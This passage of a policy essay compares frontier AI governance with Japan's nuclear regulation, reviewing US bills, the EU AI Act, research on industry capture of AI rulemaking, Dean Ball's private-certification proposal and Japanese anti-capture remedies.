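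Congress has not passed a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, describes three main proposals. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and one would require approval before release.

The US administration already has one way to stop a model. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes officials using export-control powers as a "kill switch" in a dispute over the Mythos and Fable models. It calls this authority opaque and warns that officials could use it to bypass any new law. The Japanese state may have had a similar unused power, if Justice Miura was right that the minister could already suspend a plant that failed the tsunami standards. But such a power is a poor substitute for a safety rule if nobody has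 said in advance what would trigger it.

| Rule | Who drafts it | Who checks | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' frameworks | The developer | Mainly its own staff | The developer |
| White House accord | The signatories; the companies update the standards | An internal team and a hired auditor | The developer |
| California's law | The legislature, with each company writing its own framework | State officials | Nobody in advance |
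| EU AI Act | EU lawmakers, with outside experts writing the code | The AI Office | The Commission, within the EU |
| Main bills in Congress | Members of Congress | A new federal regulator | The regulator |
| Export controls | The US administration | The US administration | The US administration |

Developers have also tried to shape international rules. At the G7 meeting in 2026, company leaders proposed a common standards framework under which governments would share some oversight with the companies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer if governments and civil society helped write the standards and the standards were enforceable. Without those conditions, the framework would resemble the tsunami method that utility researchers helped write and NISA adopted without examining it closely.

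### What research on industry influence has found

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. They asked what capture would look like, which companies were seeking influence and how those companies went about it. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasised some goals. The method they named most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews, was agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the capture of academics and nine the management of information. Seven mentioned the media, and the same number mentioned cultural capture through status.

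These numbers show how many experts thought of each route, but not how much policy changed because of it. Interviews are probably still the best way to start, because a company may set the agenda without leaving a written request.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines documents instead, to test for "information capture", in which companies gain control over a decision by supplying regulators with more technical material than anyone else can match. US agencies normally publish a proposed rule and must consider the public's comments before making it final. The researchers collected 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information from ten agencies and analysed 2,664 comments.

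The researchers used a language model to extract every source that each comment cited. When checked against documents they had labelled by hand, the extraction scored between 0.81 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length and for some organisations having written many times.

Businesses supplied less evidence than other organisations. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did. The paper suggests that firms make informal arguments and leave the legal ones to their associations. Japan's utilities also left much of their lobbying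 to their trade association, FEPC.

About 42% of the research articles cited were preprints, which have not been peer reviewed. Businesses did not differ reliably from other commenters in how often they cited their own work. But when businesses did cite their own research, 64% of it was in preprints, compared with 39% for universities. Just 38 commenters, including 13 civil society organisations and 10 businesses, made 55% of all self-citations.

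Tran and colleagues conclude that their data give little support to the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. This is a useful correction, but a developer can have influence without citing much research. Outsiders have to cite published work, while a developer can describe its own systems and be hard to contradict. Similarly, the nuclear operators who wrote the NSC's reasons on blackouts did not need many references to influence it.

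The business category also includes firms of every kind, not just frontier developers. The researchers left out attached reports and could not test whether the comments had changed any rule. They cite a separate study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Their method also could not detect the agenda-setting that Wei's experts mentioned most, because much of it happens before an agency asks for comments.

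Two other papers rely on argument rather than new data. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that new AI safety rules have many of the features that make capture likely, so lawmakers should design safeguards against it from the start. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can use safety work itself to avoid oversight. By presenting its own evaluation or training technique as the answer to a risk, a developer can encourage lawmakers to rely on voluntary standards that the industry controls.

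Yew and Judge explain how sincere safety researchers could help weaken regulation without meaning to. But their argument could make any safety work look suspicious. Regulators need tests, and developers invented many of the existing ones. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, one would have to show that companies promoted their tests to prevent stricter rules, and that lawmakers would otherwise have adopted those rules.

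### The case against a central regulator

Dean Ball accepts that regulated firms often shape the rules, but unlike most critics of the industry, he sees this as a reason not to have a single government regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that such a regulator would be a "chokepoint" for lobbyists of every kind. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers, media companies and other well-organised groups. Any of them could press the regulator to slow AI down or make it less useful, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to approve a model's legal advice. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly.

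The second, practical part of the argument is that agencies are slow to adopt new technology and Congress often gives them too little money. Ball cites the office that enforces export controls on AI chips, which is underfunded and uses outdated computer systems despite support from both parties.

Ball proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. A developer could choose to join one and, if it met the body's standards, be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse its models. The bodies would compete under government supervision. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, one of three organisations that supported the work.

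Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, is also wary of a new regulator, but would rely mostly on existing general law, such as fraud and negligence law. Dickinson argues that laws written early for one technology tend to protect the largest firms, because those firms are best organised to shape them.

Japan's experience supports part of Ball's case. NISA served national energy policy as well as the utilities, and the pressure on the later NRA over reactor lifetimes came from the government. A central regulator can therefore yield to interests other than the industry's. But the definition of capture used for Japan covers only capture by the industry a regulator oversees, so it would not include a regulator that yielded to lawyers or teachers. The remedy might also differ, because the public would probably notice AI products becoming less useful sooner than it would notice a missing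 safety test.

Private certifiers would have their own reasons to be lenient, because developers could choose among them and a certifier that rejected too many customers might lose them. Ball recognises that this could start a race to the bottom and includes safeguards, so the proposal depends heavily on the government that supervises the certifiers. Competition would also help little if every certifier used standards that the developers had written together, just as separate reviews by NISA and the NSC could not catch a mistake in the guidelines they shared.

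The NRA is also evidence that a central regulator won't necessarily be captured. It rejected a reactor at Tsuruga and banned TEPCO from moving fuel at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. It made those decisions after a disaster, however, and ideally a new AI regulator would act as independently without one.

### Where frontier AI resembles the nuclear village

Expertise is scarce in both nuclear power and frontier AI, and companies hold most of the information, including the utilities' data that NISA needed and the internal records that METR needs from developers. Ball points out that the British and American governments staffed their AI safety institutes well despite public pay scales, so the shortage of experts can be overcome, but even good staff cannot examine records that a company withholds.

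Nuclear power and frontier AI also became national priorities. Japan wanted to import less oil, and the United States wants to stay ahead of China. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America", according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). A government that both treats AI leadership as a national goal and decides how firmly to hold developers to their safety promises has a conflict of interest much like METI's.

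The closest parallel between the two cases is the reliance on voluntary measures. In Japan, the ministry thought the risk was already small and that utilities knew best how to reduce it. American officials do not generally describe AI's risks as settled, but they too have left most of the technical decisions to the companies. A US president can also easily remove a binding rule. Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to share safety test results with the government, and Trump cancelled it on his first day back in office.

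### Do the differences protect against capture?

AI developers compete, unlike Japan's regional utilities. Competition should help expose problems, since a developer can gain customers or staff when a rival's failure becomes public. It does less to prevent weak rules. A developer that fears falling behind may oppose any measure that would slow it down, even one it would accept if its rivals had to follow it too. Under the accord, the companies also meet regularly to update standards together. If they all want a lenient standard, they could act much like FEPC despite competing for customers.

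AI leaders also warn of catastrophe, whereas the utilities promised safety. Basu reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a leaked share prospectus. Such warnings remove one of the worst problems with the safety myth, because a developer can add a safeguard without contradicting its earlier assurances.

A developer can warn about future AI in general and still be overconfident about a particular model, and a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to list every risk. Warnings can also give a developer authority over the rules, because officials may assume that the people who worry most know best. Capture would then happen because officials defer to the developer's expertise, rather than because the developer reassures them.

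Careers in frontier AI are also more mobile than under Japan's lifetime employment, which makes it easier to resign and speak out, as some researchers have done. But this mobility means that evaluators and government institutes employ many former colleagues of the people they assess, and people who may want to return to AI companies, which makes a shared outlook more likely.

The most useful difference between frontier AI and Japan's nuclear industry is probably the number of governments involved. No single agency sets the rules for AI everywhere, and an American developer that wants European customers has to satisfy the EU even if US rules require little. Japan had one example of this kind of protection before 2011, when a prefecture's tsunami estimate, rather than an order from NISA, prompted the work that saved Tokai Daini.

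This protection is limited because the EU can withdraw a model only from its own market. A dangerous system that a company uses only inside its American offices would be much harder for the EU to regulate. Governments may also hold back for fear of losing investment or access to the best models. Having several regulators makes it less likely that one captured agency will decide everything, but they still need information and the will to act.

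### Which Japanese remedies would transfer

**Disclosure** would be the easiest to copy. An AI version of the form the NRA's advisers fill in should also cover shares, computing credits and special access to models, since these may matter more to a researcher than a grant. The drawbacks are mostly paperwork and some loss of privacy. The Brookings Institution already attaches a brief notice to its articles. Under Wheeler's *The empty national AI policy framework*, it names Google, Amazon and Meta as unrestricted donors and denies that any donation influenced the findings. But it does not give amounts, so a reader cannot tell how much Brookings depends on them. Disclosure would not prevent lenient advice, and the NRA's experience shows that forms can be wrong.

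Disqualification would work best for narrow tasks. A rule like the NRA's for plant reviews could bar anyone who owns a developer's shares from reviewing its models. Barring everyone who had ever worked in the industry would exclude many more qualified reviewers, because so many people with new AI doctorates go straight to companies. The NRA's exemption for research money would be a bad model for AI, since it would allow a professor whose laboratory depends on a developer's computing credits to review that developer. A better rule would compare the developer's support with the laboratory's whole budget.

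Limits on job changes are harder to design. The two-year wait that Japan imposed on departing officials until 2007 would be a long time in AI, and such a strict rule would discourage many good applicants, especially at government salaries. Industry experience also does not always make a regulator friendly to industry. Tom Wheeler led cable and mobile phone lobbying groups before chairing the US communications regulator, then imposed internet rules that those industries fought in court. A shorter ban on officials joining companies whose models they personally reviewed would address the clearest conflict of interest, though governments would probably have to pay them during the waiting period.

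Inquiry powers would add the most. The best evidence about Japan's regulators came from internal files, which the Diet commission could demand, whereas a private evaluator could only request them. An AI inquiry with similar authority could obtain incident reports, test results and drafts of safety reports, and compare them with what the company had published. It could also ask why an employee lost their job after speaking to an evaluator.

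Such an inquiry would take up companies' time and create a risk of leaks, including leaks that help other developers build dangerous systems faster. Companies might also write less down, as NISA did when it gave instructions on tsunami heights orally. Strict rules for handling information would reduce the risk of leaks more than the risk that companies write less down. An AI inquiry would be far more useful if lawmakers gave it these powers before a disaster and let it investigate near misses.

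**Publicly paid expertise** would reduce regulators' dependence on companies, which weakens all the other remedies. An illustrative agency with 500 specialists, costing an average of $500,000 each, would need $250 million a year before paying for computing. That is a large sum for a regulator but less than 1% of the $30 billion or more that, according to Basu, OpenAI was reportedly seeking from investors in September 2026. Ball doubts that Congress would keep funding such an agency. A levy on developers would avoid annual budget fights, provided the companies could not withhold the money from an agency they disliked.

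A public AI agency would need more than money. The NRA roughly doubled its staff, yet it missed the falsified earthquake data at Hamaoka because it relied on the owner's calculations. An AI agency would have to run its own tests on unreleased models, with enough computing power to repeat the developer's most important results. The law would have to require developers to give it access. Developers would lose some secrecy, and each release might be delayed.
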